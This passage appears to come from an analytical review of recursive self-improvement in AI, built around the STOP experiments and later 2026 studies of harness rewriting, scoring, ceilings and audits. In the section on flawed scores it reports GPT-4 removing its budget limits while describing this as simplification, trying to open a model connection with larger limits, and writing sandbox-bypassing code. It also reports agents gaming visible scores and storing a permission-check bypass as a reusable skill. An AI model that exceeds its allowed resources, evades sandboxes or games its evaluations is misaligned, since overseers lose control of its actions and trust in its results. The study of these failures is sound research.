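| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 37.24 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.77 |

GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are the weaker models in their families. The pattern resembles the one Zelikman and colleagues found, with gains for the stronger models and a decline for the weakest.

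The decline traces back to code that GPT-5.6 Luna added in the first round, which deletes old parts of the conversation when it gets too long. The deletions removed information the model needed, including requests from users, so it kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. GPT-5.6 Luna interpreted the longer runs as useless repetition, and over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. The code worked as intended, but GPT-5.6 Luna had misdiagnosed the problem, which is the weakness that *Mendel Gödel Machine* emphasizes.

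Luna scored 8.3 points above the seed with the engineers' harness and 9.2 points below it with its own, so it could make good use of a better harness but couldn't write one. This is about as near as the published evidence comes to running GPT-4's improvers with GPT-3.5, and it suggests that the obstacle was writing a better program. The results for GLM-5.3-Flash are less clear, because its scores stayed close to the seed's with both harnesses.

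The comparison with STOP has limits. Xu's procedure accepts any new version that runs and passes a few engineering checks, without comparing its score with the old version's. STOP's seed chooses among candidates by score, and a similar check might have rejected Luna's edits early. Each weaker model also went through the process only once, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between runs.

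The coding skill needed for self-improvement evidently rises with the difficulty of the job. GPT-5.6 Luna is almost certainly a far better programmer than the GPT-4 of March 2023, and with the seed harness it solved 51% of the test tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding software engineering benchmark. If the required skill were fixed at a level the 2023 GPT-4 had reached, Luna should have succeeded too. Luna's job was harder, though. STOP's improver is a short program that works on a single puzzle, while Luna had to read 60 records from five domains and foresee how each edit would affect all of them.

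GLM-5.3-Flash is an opposite case that supports the same conclusion. In a second stage, it worked mainly on a new benchmark, where nearly all the tasks involving images timed out in the first batch. This made the problem obvious, and the model added an image-viewing tool and gained 17 points on those tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, gained about 10. The same frozen model can therefore do poorly in one setting and well in another.

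The strong models' gains also bear on whether a scaffold only draws out ability a model already has. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously ended in an error or a timeout, so the new harness mostly let the model finish work it could already do. More than half of GLM-5.3's improvement came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly. Xu takes this as a sign that a harness can improve a model's problem-solving as well as remove technical faults. The improvement could equally come from ability that the old harness left unused, and success rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

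Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, did vary the writer and the user separately. One model attempted tasks, and another, the updater, read the records and revised the first model's written guidance. This guidance consisted of skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories. They tried seven updaters with the same three task-solving models. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the smallest updater, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6.

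Weak models may be good enough to write notes for an agent but still not good enough to rewrite the program that runs it. These updaters wrote advice, and the tools and control code stayed fixed. A solver can ignore bad advice and still finish the task, whereas code that deletes the user's request affects every conversation long enough to trigger it. Luna's case is the better guide to STOP because an improver in STOP is control code.

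The gains depended more on which model was using the guidance. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, the best of three updaters added 19.3 points for the mid-level Qwen3-235B, 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B, and 2.6 for Opus 4.6, which already solved 74% of the tasks. On the benchmark SkillsBench, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When they did load a skill, Qwen3-32B followed the guidance 14% of the time and Opus 4.6 followed it 76% of the time.

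They conclude that the weakest models benefit least, but their figures support this on only one of the three benchmarks. Qwen3-32B gained more points than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and the same number, 5.8, on SkillsBench. The failures to load and follow guidance are real, but they should matter less in STOP because the improver's code runs without the model having to load or follow it. The model only has to answer the prompts it receives.

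Better guidance can also make up for some lack of ability. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found that a skill that helped frontier models left weak models unchanged or worse off, even though it already stated the requirements they were violating. When weak models rewrote their own skills over five rounds using only evidence from their attempts, they tended to drift. They kept their gains when they also received a fixed guide to revising skills, based on an analysis of how such skills go wrong for weak models. This is the best support for the view that STOP's seed was a poor fit for GPT-3.5, although the guide gave the weak models knowledge they had not worked out themselves.

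A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) used one procedure to revise harnesses for three models and eight programming languages. Most combinations improved, and the study interprets the resulting harnesses partly as compensating for each model's particular gaps. If GPT-4's improvers made up for its tendency to write programs that ran too long, they might do little for GPT-3.5, which wrote such programs less often. Swapping the models' improvers could then make GPT-3.5 look unable to use a good scaffold when it only needed a different one. A careful version of the experiment would include improvers from several GPT-4 runs.

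These results suggest that the threshold depends on the job, the guidance and the checks as well as on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna's score ranged from 37% to 55% across its three tests, even though its weights stayed the same.

### Does the threshold lie in introspection?

Zhang and colleagues have a more ambitious explanation for why some self-improving systems decay. Building on von Neumann's complexity threshold for machines that build machines, they conjecture that the equivalent for AI is a threshold of introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operation accurately enough to find and correct its faults. Below the threshold, errors accumulate and performance levels off or falls. In an informal version of the claim, systems at or above it improve with every round. STOP looks like an example, with GPT-4 above the threshold and the two weaker models below it.

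The STOP runs can neither confirm nor refute the conjecture, however. Zhang and colleagues judge that even the language models of 2026 have not crossed the threshold, so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 would both be below it. They also allow that improvement below the threshold may be partial, depend on external scaffolding, or be vulnerable to degradation, which is consistent with both GPT-4's rise and GPT-3.5's fall. And since they have no numerical measure of how well a system models itself, nobody can check how close a particular model is to the threshold.

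Their formal construction is easier to compare with STOP. It requires a program that has a description of itself, simulates that description for a limited time, evaluates the result and modifies its code accordingly. STOP's rough counterparts are the improver's access to its own code, û's trial runs and the model's proposals. STOP had these parts with all three models, but the average rose with GPT-4 and fell with the other two.

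So the arrangement alone can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues accept this in the formal version of their conjecture, where the introspective architecture is necessary for sustained self-modification but doesn't guarantee that performance will keep rising. That also depends on how the system evaluates and makes changes, and GPT-3.5's changes were more often broken. Measuring how often each model's candidates match their parents, the quantity assumed in the table of four rounds, would test this simpler explanation directly, without a theory of introspection.

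## The improvement strategies GPT-4 wrote

Zelikman and colleagues print about a dozen of the improvers GPT-4 wrote. Readers can see from the code what each one changes, but not how much the change helped. They call their list of strategies descriptive and non-exhaustive, and they don't score each strategy separately. Some strategies were never selected, and some of the examples started from an earlier version of the seed.

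Even selection is weak evidence that a strategy helped, because the seed never compares its candidates with the program it started from.

A candidate can also be accepted by luck. In their audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues consider a loop in which no candidate is better than the starting program and the scores differ only through noise. If the loop tries 25 candidates and accepts each one that beats the highest score so far, it accepts 2.9 on average. This average is the sum of each candidate's chance of setting a new record, which is 1/2 for the first, 1/3 for the second, and so on down to 1/26 for the last.

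### How the strategies work as scaffolds

GPT-4's most common strategy was beam search, which keeps several good attempts and continues from each. One printed version asks for ten programs, keeps the best three, asks for five revisions of each, and returns the best revision. It requests the first ten at a high temperature, which makes them more varied, and the revisions at a lower one. Because it returns only a revision, it can lose a better program from the first ten.

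A genetic algorithm keeps a population of solutions, combines pairs of them, makes small changes called mutations, and favors the solutions that score best. Many of the versions GPT-4 wrote treat programs as strings of letters. One version replaces random characters with lower-case letters, which usually breaks the code, much as random replacements harmed GPT-3.5's longer programs. It also combines two programs by joining the start of one to the end of the other, often in the middle of a line. It discards the parents after each generation, so it loses the working programs it started with.

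In the workable form, the language model makes the mutations. One of GPT-4's programs joins pairs of solutions at line breaks, then sends each result back to GPT-4 with a request to improve it. The joined programs may be just as broken, but GPT-4 can try to repair them. The parents also compete with the offspring for the ten places in the next generation, so good parents can survive a bad batch of offspring. However, ten generations of ten offspring take 100 requests, while two of the other printed programs make at most five. Only a small share of GPT-4's genetic algorithms used the model for both combining and mutating.

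Another improver works on one function at a time. Suppose a program has five functions that all need rewriting, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete rewrite gets all five right 3% of the time, and 20 complete rewrites include a correct one 47% of the time. If the improver instead requests four versions of each function, which is also 20 answers, it can assemble a correct program 72% of the time, as long as the score rises whenever one function is fixed.

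The printed program can't do this because it inserts every new function into the original program instead of the best version so far. The program it returns therefore has at most one improved function.

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, which can help a search escape a dead end. A candidate that scores Δ lower than the current solution replaces it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls as the search goes on. GPT-4's program also uses T as the language model's temperature setting. Zelikman and colleagues knew of no earlier scaffold based on annealing.

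The program starts at a temperature of T = 1, which is far too high for scores between 0 and 1, because it accepts a candidate that scores 0.1 lower 90% of the time. It also adds the original solution to the end of every batch, so at that temperature it would usually replace an improvement of 0.1 with the original.

Bandit methods take their name from slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and deal with choosing among options whose payoffs are uncertain. A common rule picks the option with the highest value of

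average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. The second term gives a bonus to options that the search has rarely tried. GPT-4 wrote one improver that uses this rule to choose which solution to work on, and another that uses it to choose a temperature.

Neither works as intended. The first never puts its chosen solution into the request, so it keeps prompting GPT-4 to improve the original. The second would stop with an error on its first pass, because it looks for the best temperature in a list that is still empty.

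Zelikman and colleagues describe one program, a local search that swaps round brackets for square ones, as ineffective. The other faults are easier to miss because the code's comments and variable names match the strategy it is supposed to carry out. A faulty improver can still beat the seed if it collects more answers and keeps the best. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of GPT-4's improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the seed on them. Even that program computes adjusted temperatures that its loop never uses, but it collects three times as many answers as the seed. A strategy's name is therefore a poor guide to why an improver scored well.

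*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* has a similar example from 2026. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code and grades each version on data hidden from that agent. The final agent included a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule over test runs, they found that it had never changed which solution was chosen.

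AIDE² also reports grades for its proposed rewrites, which STOP's list of strategies lacks. Its longest reported run accepted seven of 99 proposals, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Across three runs, many of the rejected proposals resembled textbook methods. A genetic algorithm with several separate populations scored 0.021 below the version it was meant to replace, and a bandit-like method that adjusted for variance scored 0.080 below. But a simpler bandit method became part of the final agent. A textbook algorithm may help or hurt depending on how it fits the rest of the program, so a list of proposed strategies is weak evidence of how often they worked.

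### Were the strategies new?

GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before researchers had introduced most scaffolding techniques. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Zelikman and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had proposed several of these techniques "despite not having them in its training data". In the final version, they say only that the techniques came after the training cutoff, which is a safer claim because they had no access to the details of the data.

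GPT-4 could not have copied its beam search from Tree of Thoughts, a similar method, because the Tree of Thoughts paper appeared in May 2023 and STOP used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. But beam search itself is decades old, and programmers had long used it to choose the words that a language model produces. GPT-4 could have arrived at a similar scaffold by applying a familiar algorithm to a new kind of object. Simulated annealing wasn't new to language processing either, since researchers had used it to paraphrase sentences in 2020.

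Zelikman and colleagues concede most of this in an appendix, where they say that GPT-4 certainly didn't invent genetic algorithms or simulated annealing and that judgments of novelty will always be subjective. They still consider it new to search for such ideas automatically and apply them to recursive self-improvement. They also point out that many human-designed scaffolds, including Tree of Thoughts, adapt existing optimization techniques.

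Adapting an old algorithm should count as an innovation for GPT-4 if it counts as one for people. But the adaptation has to work, and GPT-4's didn't always. Textbook genetic algorithms often mutate strings of symbols, so GPT-4 could have written the version that scrambles letters largely from memory. Having the language model make the mutations requires noticing that random edits break code and that the model can make sensible ones. Some of GPT-4's programs used the model this way, but most didn't.

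GPT-4 can make an improver better by adding a strategy from its training data. If a program keeps only one attempt and GPT-4 adds a working beam search, the program has improved, even though beam search is an old idea. The lack of novelty is therefore not an objection on the weak reading.

The source of the ideas matters more on the strong reading. The seed can already draw on everything GPT-4 retains from training, so a later improver that adds another textbook method may be doing nothing the seed couldn't have done. To meet the strong reading, it would have to produce better improvers from the same knowledge, for instance by prompting GPT-4 more effectively or rejecting broken adaptations more reliably. The list of strategies can't show whether this happened. The authors also didn't believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts had designed, so the generated code gives little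 reason to think that GPT-4 had gone beyond existing knowledge.

### When the score was wrong

All these programs were compared by their scores, which were sometimes wrong. For the parity puzzle, the researchers first calculated accuracy by dividing the number of predictions that matched the correct labels by the number of labels. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which produced an "accuracy" of over 1000%.

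Measured accuracy can exceed 100% if the code returns 20 predictions as a column while the 20 labels are in a row. The numerical library NumPy then compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons. Random guesses match about half the time, and dividing about 200 matches by 20 gives 1000%. The utility printed in the paper flattens both arrays before comparing them.

An error like this could easily determine which improver is chosen. Suppose an improver returns such a solution for one of the five copies of the puzzle and solutions with 60% accuracy for the other four. It would average 248%, while an improver whose solutions were always perfect would average 100%.

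STOP limits how many requests an improver may make to the model and how often it may call the utility. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs initially stayed within them anyway. But the programs that exceeded them performed better, so the improver selected those. In the spam-filter example, making 25 requests instead of five would raise the chance of getting a good program from 67% to 99.6%. An improver that exceeds its limits can therefore score higher without a better method. GPT-4 also often removed the limits when revising the code, describing this as simplification, and at least one program tried to create a new connection to the model with larger limits.

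In a separate test of 10,000 outputs from each model, 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's contained code that appeared to bypass a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs.

A flawed score does more damage when it selects the next improver than when it selects, for example, a spam filter. A bad spam filter doesn't affect the optimizer that produced it, but an improver decides how many answers the next round requests and which of them to keep. If an improver gets the highest score by ignoring its budget, its successors start from code that ignores the budget, and the extra attempts help them find more ways to raise the flawed score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a similar danger from noise, where one wrongly accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search because later rounds edit it.

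Misleading gains are common even without recursion. *SpecBench (2026)* includes a study in which coding agents built on three frontier models repeatedly optimized programs against a visible score. Of the GPU code optimizations, 73.8% raised that score without improving performance on the real tasks. The same was true of 46.8% of the optimizations of programs that solve algorithmic problems.

STOP's researchers tested their improvers on new parity puzzles, which guards against solutions that fit only the original ones. This test wouldn't catch an error in the scoring formula if the same formula scored the new puzzles. Chen and colleagues make the general point that new tasks are not enough if the final grader shares the errors of the one that guided the search. A scoring error that added only five points could have been mistaken for progress, whereas an accuracy of 1000% is obviously impossible.

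AIDE² selects rewrites using a different score from the one the agent can see while it works. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible score, so AIDE² might have accepted them if it had selected by that score. Faulty scoring doesn't always lead to exploitation, though. One of AIDE²'s scoring scripts crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this.

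*The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026)* lets the evaluators change along with the agents, on the grounds that systems with a fixed criterion remain exposed to reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended job). A new evaluator must pass a check against known correct answers before it replaces the old one, so some fixed standard remains.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents (2026)* examines whether agents can decide which changes to keep without scoring candidates on tasks. Without scoring, STOP would not have recorded an accuracy of 1000%. But GPT-4 also proposed replacing letters at random as an improvement, and scoring made it possible to reject such programs.

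## Whether the gains last and build on one another

STOP's gains last in the sense that the improved code remains available for later use, but GPT-4 itself learns nothing. A gain from one round survives later rounds in some runs but not in others. The STOP experiments didn't measure whether each gain makes the next one easier to achieve, which Good's intelligence explosion would need.

### What remains after a round

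In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) measure an update's persistence by how long it affects a system, whether for one episode, several sessions or many versions. They call a change local improvement if it ends with the episode, and persistent adaptation if it carries over into later work. Suppose an improver tries 20 versions of a spam filter and returns the best. The improver's own code hasn't changed, so it starts the next task no better off. Self-application replaces that code, so every later task runs on the new version.

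Gong and colleagues use "recursive development" only for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. STOP qualifies because its improver is such a procedure. But the definition does not require the procedure to get better, so a run in which every improver was worse than the last would also qualify.

STOP is worth its many model calls because the code it produces can be reused. Zelikman and colleagues used about 3,000 calls to GPT-4 per round in each run, so ten rounds would take about 30,000. They describe this as "pre-optimization", a large amount of computation done once so that people can use the resulting improver on many tasks. An improver from one run beat the seed on five new tasks without further self-application, so its code was useful outside the run that produced it.

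Faults last in the same way as gains. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both get around a permission check. One saves nothing, so the harm ends with that task, while the other stores the trick as a reusable skill and applies it in later tasks. An improver without its budget limits is like the second agent because its successors start from its code.

GPT-4 retains no information from a run, because its weights don't change and each request contains only what the improver puts into the prompt. Any gains are stored only in the improved code.

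One could still say that the whole system had learned something. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) points out that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean its weights alone and sometimes the model together with the program that runs it. If the system includes the improver, it can retain information that reduces the work needed for later tasks. Sunehag uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach at each level of work, and "grind" for success that takes a lot of work. An improver that writes better prompts and gets better solutions from the same number of answers has improved the system's grasp, while one that only asks for more answers is grinding. The improver tested on the five new tasks collects three times as many answers as the seed, so at least some of its advantage may be grind.

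### The record over rounds

With GPT-4, the average score of five runs rose over the first three rounds of self-application. The scores come from 50 parity puzzles that the runs had not used. In the paper's first version, the caption for this result said that STOP "monotonically" improves the average, meaning that the average never goes down. The final version uses "consistently", which is vaguer and implies less about further rounds.

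Both versions of the paper warn that results can get worse during a single run. An improver that has become better at parity programs may still write a worse successor. Scores also vary because GPT-4's answers vary, so an improver can seem to get worse just by chance. The average across runs can still rise. If three of five runs gain 8, 6 and 5 points and the other two lose 2 and 4, the average rises by 2.6.

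There were also only three rounds. If self-application had no effect, the averages for the seed and the three rounds after it would still rise in order one time in 24 by chance. If the first round produced a large real gain and the next two did nothing, the averages for rounds one to three would rise in order one time in six. The rising order is therefore reasonable evidence that self-application helped, but much weaker evidence that the second and third rounds added anything. The size of each rise also matters, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

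STOP returns the improver from the last round, even if an earlier one was better. Anyone running it could avoid losing a good improver by saving every version and testing them all on fresh puzzles at the end. But after a bad round, the next round would still start from the worse improver, because STOP carries only one forward. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that some approaches may benefit from keeping a population of improvers.

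### Ten rounds of changes to one improver

The improver with the longest history in the paper came from a run of ten rounds. In the first round, GPT-4 set the temperature according to how many calls the improver had already made. In the second, it added a rule for stopping early and varied the number of messages per call. Its most distinctive change came in the seventh round, when it had the improver choose at random between exploring at a high temperature to get unusual proposals and exploiting at a low one to refine what already worked. In the eighth round, GPT-4 added a counter to determine which of the two was more useful.

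The finished program keeps several good solutions and explores with a probability called ε (epsilon), which it adjusts during the search. For example, if exploring had led to a better solution in three of its last ten attempts and exploiting in one of its last ten, the program would raise ε. It also gradually lowers the temperature and has rules for stopping and resetting the search.

At least in this run, some of these changes survived long enough for later ones to build on them. The seventh round's idea relies on varying the temperature, which GPT-4 had introduced in the first round, and the counter would have had nothing to compare before the seventh.

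Zelikman and colleagues present this history as an exception. Although the seed program prompts GPT-4 for novel and non-trivial improvements, they observed that the changes appeared to become less creative and smaller over the rounds. Later changes mostly kept the program's central idea and extended it, such as by adding caching, a temperature schedule, or more entries to a list of hints. One reason may be that GPT-4 is given only the current program. If that program is already built around one method, extending the method is a more obvious proposal than replacing it.

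The observation is about the size of the code changes, and the authors don't report how much each change raised the score. A small edit can help a lot. For instance, GPT-4's program for improving one function at a time could return at most one improved function because it inserted each new function into the original program. Correcting that would take a few words and might help more than a new search strategy. Smaller changes are therefore only a hint that the gains were shrinking.

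### Building on earlier work without getting better at improvement

A system can build on its earlier work indefinitely without becoming more efficient. Sunehag illustrates this with a program that reads a growing string of bits and reports after each new bit whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the program starts from scratch each time, it takes n + 1 steps for a string of n bits. If it saves its last answer and its place in the string, it needs only two steps each time. The first ten strings then take 20 steps in total instead of 65.

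Sunehag calls this pattern "cumulative deepening". Later achievements would take more and more work from the original starting point, but saved results reduce the work that remains. The tenth answer takes two steps, just like the second, so the program never gets faster at producing the next one. The ten-round improver may be a similar case. Writing all of it at once from the seed would probably be harder than adding the counter to the seventh version, but this doesn't mean the seventh version was better than the seed at finding its next improvement.

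Sunehag proposes a criterion called positive recursive gain. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must either need less work than its predecessor to make a further improvement of similar size, or make a larger one within the same limits on work and information. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue over successive generations, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work throughout.

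In an invented example, the seed scores 61% and needs 20 answers from GPT-4 to produce an improver that scores 64%. If the new improver then produces one that scores 67% with 12 answers, that round meets the criterion. Reaching 65% with fewer answers than the seed would need wouldn't be enough, because the new improver starts only one point away. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement relative to the system that produced it.

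This is more demanding than the strong reading. A later improver may write better improvers than an earlier one would from the same code, but it has to improve a better program, which may be harder. If its skill rises by a quarter while the difficulty doubles, the next gain will take more work, even though the strong reading holds. This happened with the lathes that halved their remaining error each time. Each was better at making lathes than the one before, but gained less accuracy.

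STOP clearly meets the requirement that each improver help produce its successor, since changing an improver's code can change what it writes. The experiments don't settle whether it meets the rest of the criterion. Every improver had the same limits, so gains that grew each round would have been evidence for the criterion, but the authors' remark about shrinking changes is evidence against it. One could test it directly by counting how many GPT-4 answers each improver needed to raise its own score by three points. Because those answers vary, Sunehag would compare the numbers needed to succeed with the same probability, such as 80%.

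The criterion can also be met only a limited number of times. If an improvement of a given size takes 20 answers at first, that number can fall at most 19 times before it reaches one. A longer series would need larger improvements or more information in each task.

### The ceiling that a frozen model sets

Zelikman and colleagues call the unchanging language model a "fundamental limitation". If improvers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and one has the highest expected score with GPT-4 under a fixed budget. In one printed version of the meta-utility, an improver may call GPT-4 five times for each task and receive up to five answers per call. Self-application can search for the best program that works within those 25 answers, but it can't go beyond that program without a different model or a larger budget.

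If scores keep rising towards a ceiling, the gains must eventually shrink. Suppose the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain cannot exceed 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points, however many rounds there are, so an improver that started at 61% would never pass 81%.

Such a limit would be hard to recognize from a short record. The table compares these gains with a series in which round n adds 10/n points. That series has no limit of its own and would keep growing until it reached the end of the scale.

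| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if round n adds 10/n points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 29.3 |

The totals differ by less than a point after three rounds and by more than nine after ten. Noise could easily hide the smaller difference in an average of five runs, so STOP's published averages can't show how far it could have improved.

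The scale would also hide acceleration. An improver that starts at 61% has only 39 points left to gain. If its first three gains were 5, 10 and 20 points, the next could be at most 4, even if the improver were better than ever at improving itself. If an improver instead halved its error rate every round, the rate would fall from 39% to 19.5% and then to 9.8%, so its gains in points would shrink even though it removed the same proportion of errors each time. Harder tasks, or a score without an upper limit, would make it easier to tell whether the process was failing or the test had become too easy.

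Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same tension in a mathematical model of AI research as a whole. The model compares how strongly a gain in research ability feeds into later research with how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. The ratio is

R = χa/σ

where a is the strength of the feedback, χ is the fraction of it that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. When R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. When R is below 1, they fade.

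If a line of research has a fixed limit, σ rises without bound near it and R falls towards zero. In Burtsev's simplest version, progress x runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and σ is β/(1 − x), where β sets how steeply the difficulty rises. If a = 6, β = 2 and χ = 1, then R = 3(1 − x), which starts at 3 and drops to 1 when the research is two thirds of the way to its limit. Improvements reinforce one another up to that point, and less and less after it. These numbers are assumptions, and STOP is far simpler than a research organization, but the model shows how a process could reinforce itself for a while and still level off.

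The best reply to the ceiling argument is that the ceiling may be very high. The program around a frozen model can divide a problem, test attempts and run its own algorithms, so the model doesn't have to solve the problem in a single answer. In Xu's experiments, changing only the harness made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate. Zelikman and colleagues warn that people who don't test strong scaffolds may misjudge what future models can do.

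The parity puzzle leaves plenty of room for improvement. Each puzzle uses 10 bits, so there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden rules. A short program can compare every rule with the 100 training examples, about 5% of which have wrong labels. The correct rule should match about 95 examples and each wrong rule about 50, so the correct one is easy to pick out. A good enough improver could score close to 100% by getting GPT-4 to write this program. The main obstacle on this task is therefore finding the right request and recognizing the right answer, and the maximum possible score may limit gains more than the model does.

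Burtsev also allows for a new architecture, training method or scientific idea to raise the limit and start another period in which improvements reinforce one another. The obvious way to raise STOP's limit is to replace GPT-4 with a better model, but it is unclear whether the old gains would last after the change.

### Keeping the gains when the model changes

OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4 that STOP used, so anyone who wants to use the improvers printed in the paper has to run them with a different model. Zelikman and colleagues don't report testing an evolved improver with any model other than the one that wrote it.

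Scaffolds can help models they weren't designed for. Both GLM models in Xu's experiments scored at least slightly higher with Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own Claude models, than with the seed harness. But engineers designed Claude Code and have used it on a wide range of work, whereas a STOP improver comes from a search that rewarded good results with one model on one puzzle. *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, a closer comparison, found that a skill which helped frontier models did nothing for weaker ones or made them worse. Replacing GPT-4 with a 2026 model would instead mean moving from a weaker model to a stronger one, so neither result shows whether an improver found with GPT-4 would help the newer model.

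An improver may also depend on details of the model. Much of the ten-round improver's method is changing the temperature, which would do nothing or cause an error if the model's provider doesn't let users set it.

Even an improver that works perfectly with a new model may add nothing. In the spam-filter example, collecting more answers helps because only one in five is good. If a newer model gives a good answer nine times out of ten, at least one of five answers will be good 99.999% of the time, so collecting more would barely help. The same improver might be valuable again on a harder task where the new model usually fails. A fair test would therefore run the seed and the evolved improver with the new model, on tasks hard enough that the seed often fails.

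### Writing gains into the weights

Any program that calls the model benefits from a gain stored in the model's weights, whatever scaffold it uses. Zelikman and colleagues foresaw that developers might improve both the weights and the scaffold as companies began to offer fine-tuning of closed models.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a loop can work when training a model to solve mathematics problems. The method uses one model in two roles. The student receives a problem and writes a solution. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives both the problem and a correct solution, and gives probabilities for what should come next at each point in the student's attempt. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

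An earlier version of this method kept the teacher frozen. Yin and colleagues instead replace the teacher after every update with a copy of the improved student, so what the model learns in one round can affect the teaching in the next. To test the effect of these replacements, they also ran the same procedure with a frozen teacher. They measured average accuracy over 12 attempts at each of 120 competition problems.

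| Model | Before training | Frozen teacher | Updated teacher | Untrained model in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 48.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 25.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The comparison between the two teachers is close to what the meta-level criterion requires, because the teacher is part of what produces the improvement. Letting the teacher change added 18 points for the larger model and 35 for the smaller one. When shown a fixed set of wrong solutions, the teacher initially assigned a 90% probability to stopping at the end. After 200 training steps, this fell to 41%, so the teacher became much more likely to encourage further work on a wrong answer.

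The last column makes the result less impressive. These Qwen models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, but it was turned off for the training and the other tests. In thinking mode, the untrained 8B model already scored 62.1%, and the untrained 4B model did as well as the trained one. Training also made the 8B model's answers almost five times as long. Much of the gain may therefore have come from getting the model to use an ability it already had, which is also a common explanation for gains from scaffolds. The method also needs correct solutions from a person or another system, and Yin and colleagues used 14,717 problems that came with solutions.

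The gains levelled off even when the weights changed. With an updated teacher, the 4B model's accuracy peaked after 50 training steps and then fell, while the 8B model's peaked at step 150. Yin and colleagues kept the 4B model's accuracy near 61% through step 200 by also training it on shorter, correct versions of its own solutions, but it still stopped improving.

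## Later comparisons of improved and unimproved improvers

By October 2026, dozens of groups had built systems that they called recursively self-improving, but few had tested whether the part that makes the improvements had got better. To measure how few, Chen and colleagues audited papers on the preprint server arXiv that had "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Their search, which ran up to October 17, 2026, found 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They left out surveys, proposals and pure theory, and kept the 114 that reported results from running an improvement loop. The audit's main counts cover the 90 of these in which the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

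An AI assistant first read each paper and proposed answers to 30 questions about it. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in all but three. The assistant's answers were right only about 81% of the time, and nobody checked most of its other answers individually. The comparisons between improvers got more care, because a separate coder, who also hadn't seen the earlier answers, went through all 43 works that claimed a better improver or seemed to test one.

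Of the 90 studies, 81 (90%) tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it, and 54 (60%) tested it on tasks that were not used to choose it. The 60% figure is probably too high, since the share was 45% in the sample that people checked. Only 20 studies (22%) repeated the whole loop and tested the results of at least two runs.

In 26 studies, the researchers claimed that the improver itself had become better. Of these studies, 23 included a comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of them, but the comparisons tested different things.

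| Comparison | Studies | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, matched budget | 4 | Whether the later improver does more with that starting point |
| Earlier and later improver, same start, budget not shown to match | 3 | The same, unless one improver spent more |
| Changing improver against frozen improver, over a run | 7 | Whether it pays to let the improver change |
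| Other, such as freezing the evaluator or using a rival method | 9 | Whether some other part or method matters |
| None | 3 | Nothing about the improver |

Four out of 26 is 15%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 34%. STOP is one of the four.

### Why the starting point matters

In an ordinary run, each improver works on the code the previous one produced, so a smaller gain may mean that the later improver is worse or only that the code is harder to improve.

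Starting from equal scores doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B, perhaps because B has one simple fault. If a run shows the earlier improver working on A and the later one working on B, the later one will seem better even though either could have made the same gains.

| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
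|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (seen) | 0.8 (not seen) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not seen) | 0.8 (seen) |

The later improver seems eight times as good, although the two are identical. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the state of a system fully determines which improver it has, ordinary runs can't measure how good the improver is, however many there are, because each state always appears with the same improver. Filling in the missing cells of the table requires an experiment that applies an improver to a state it didn't reach by itself. This is the same-start comparison, which they call a swap test.

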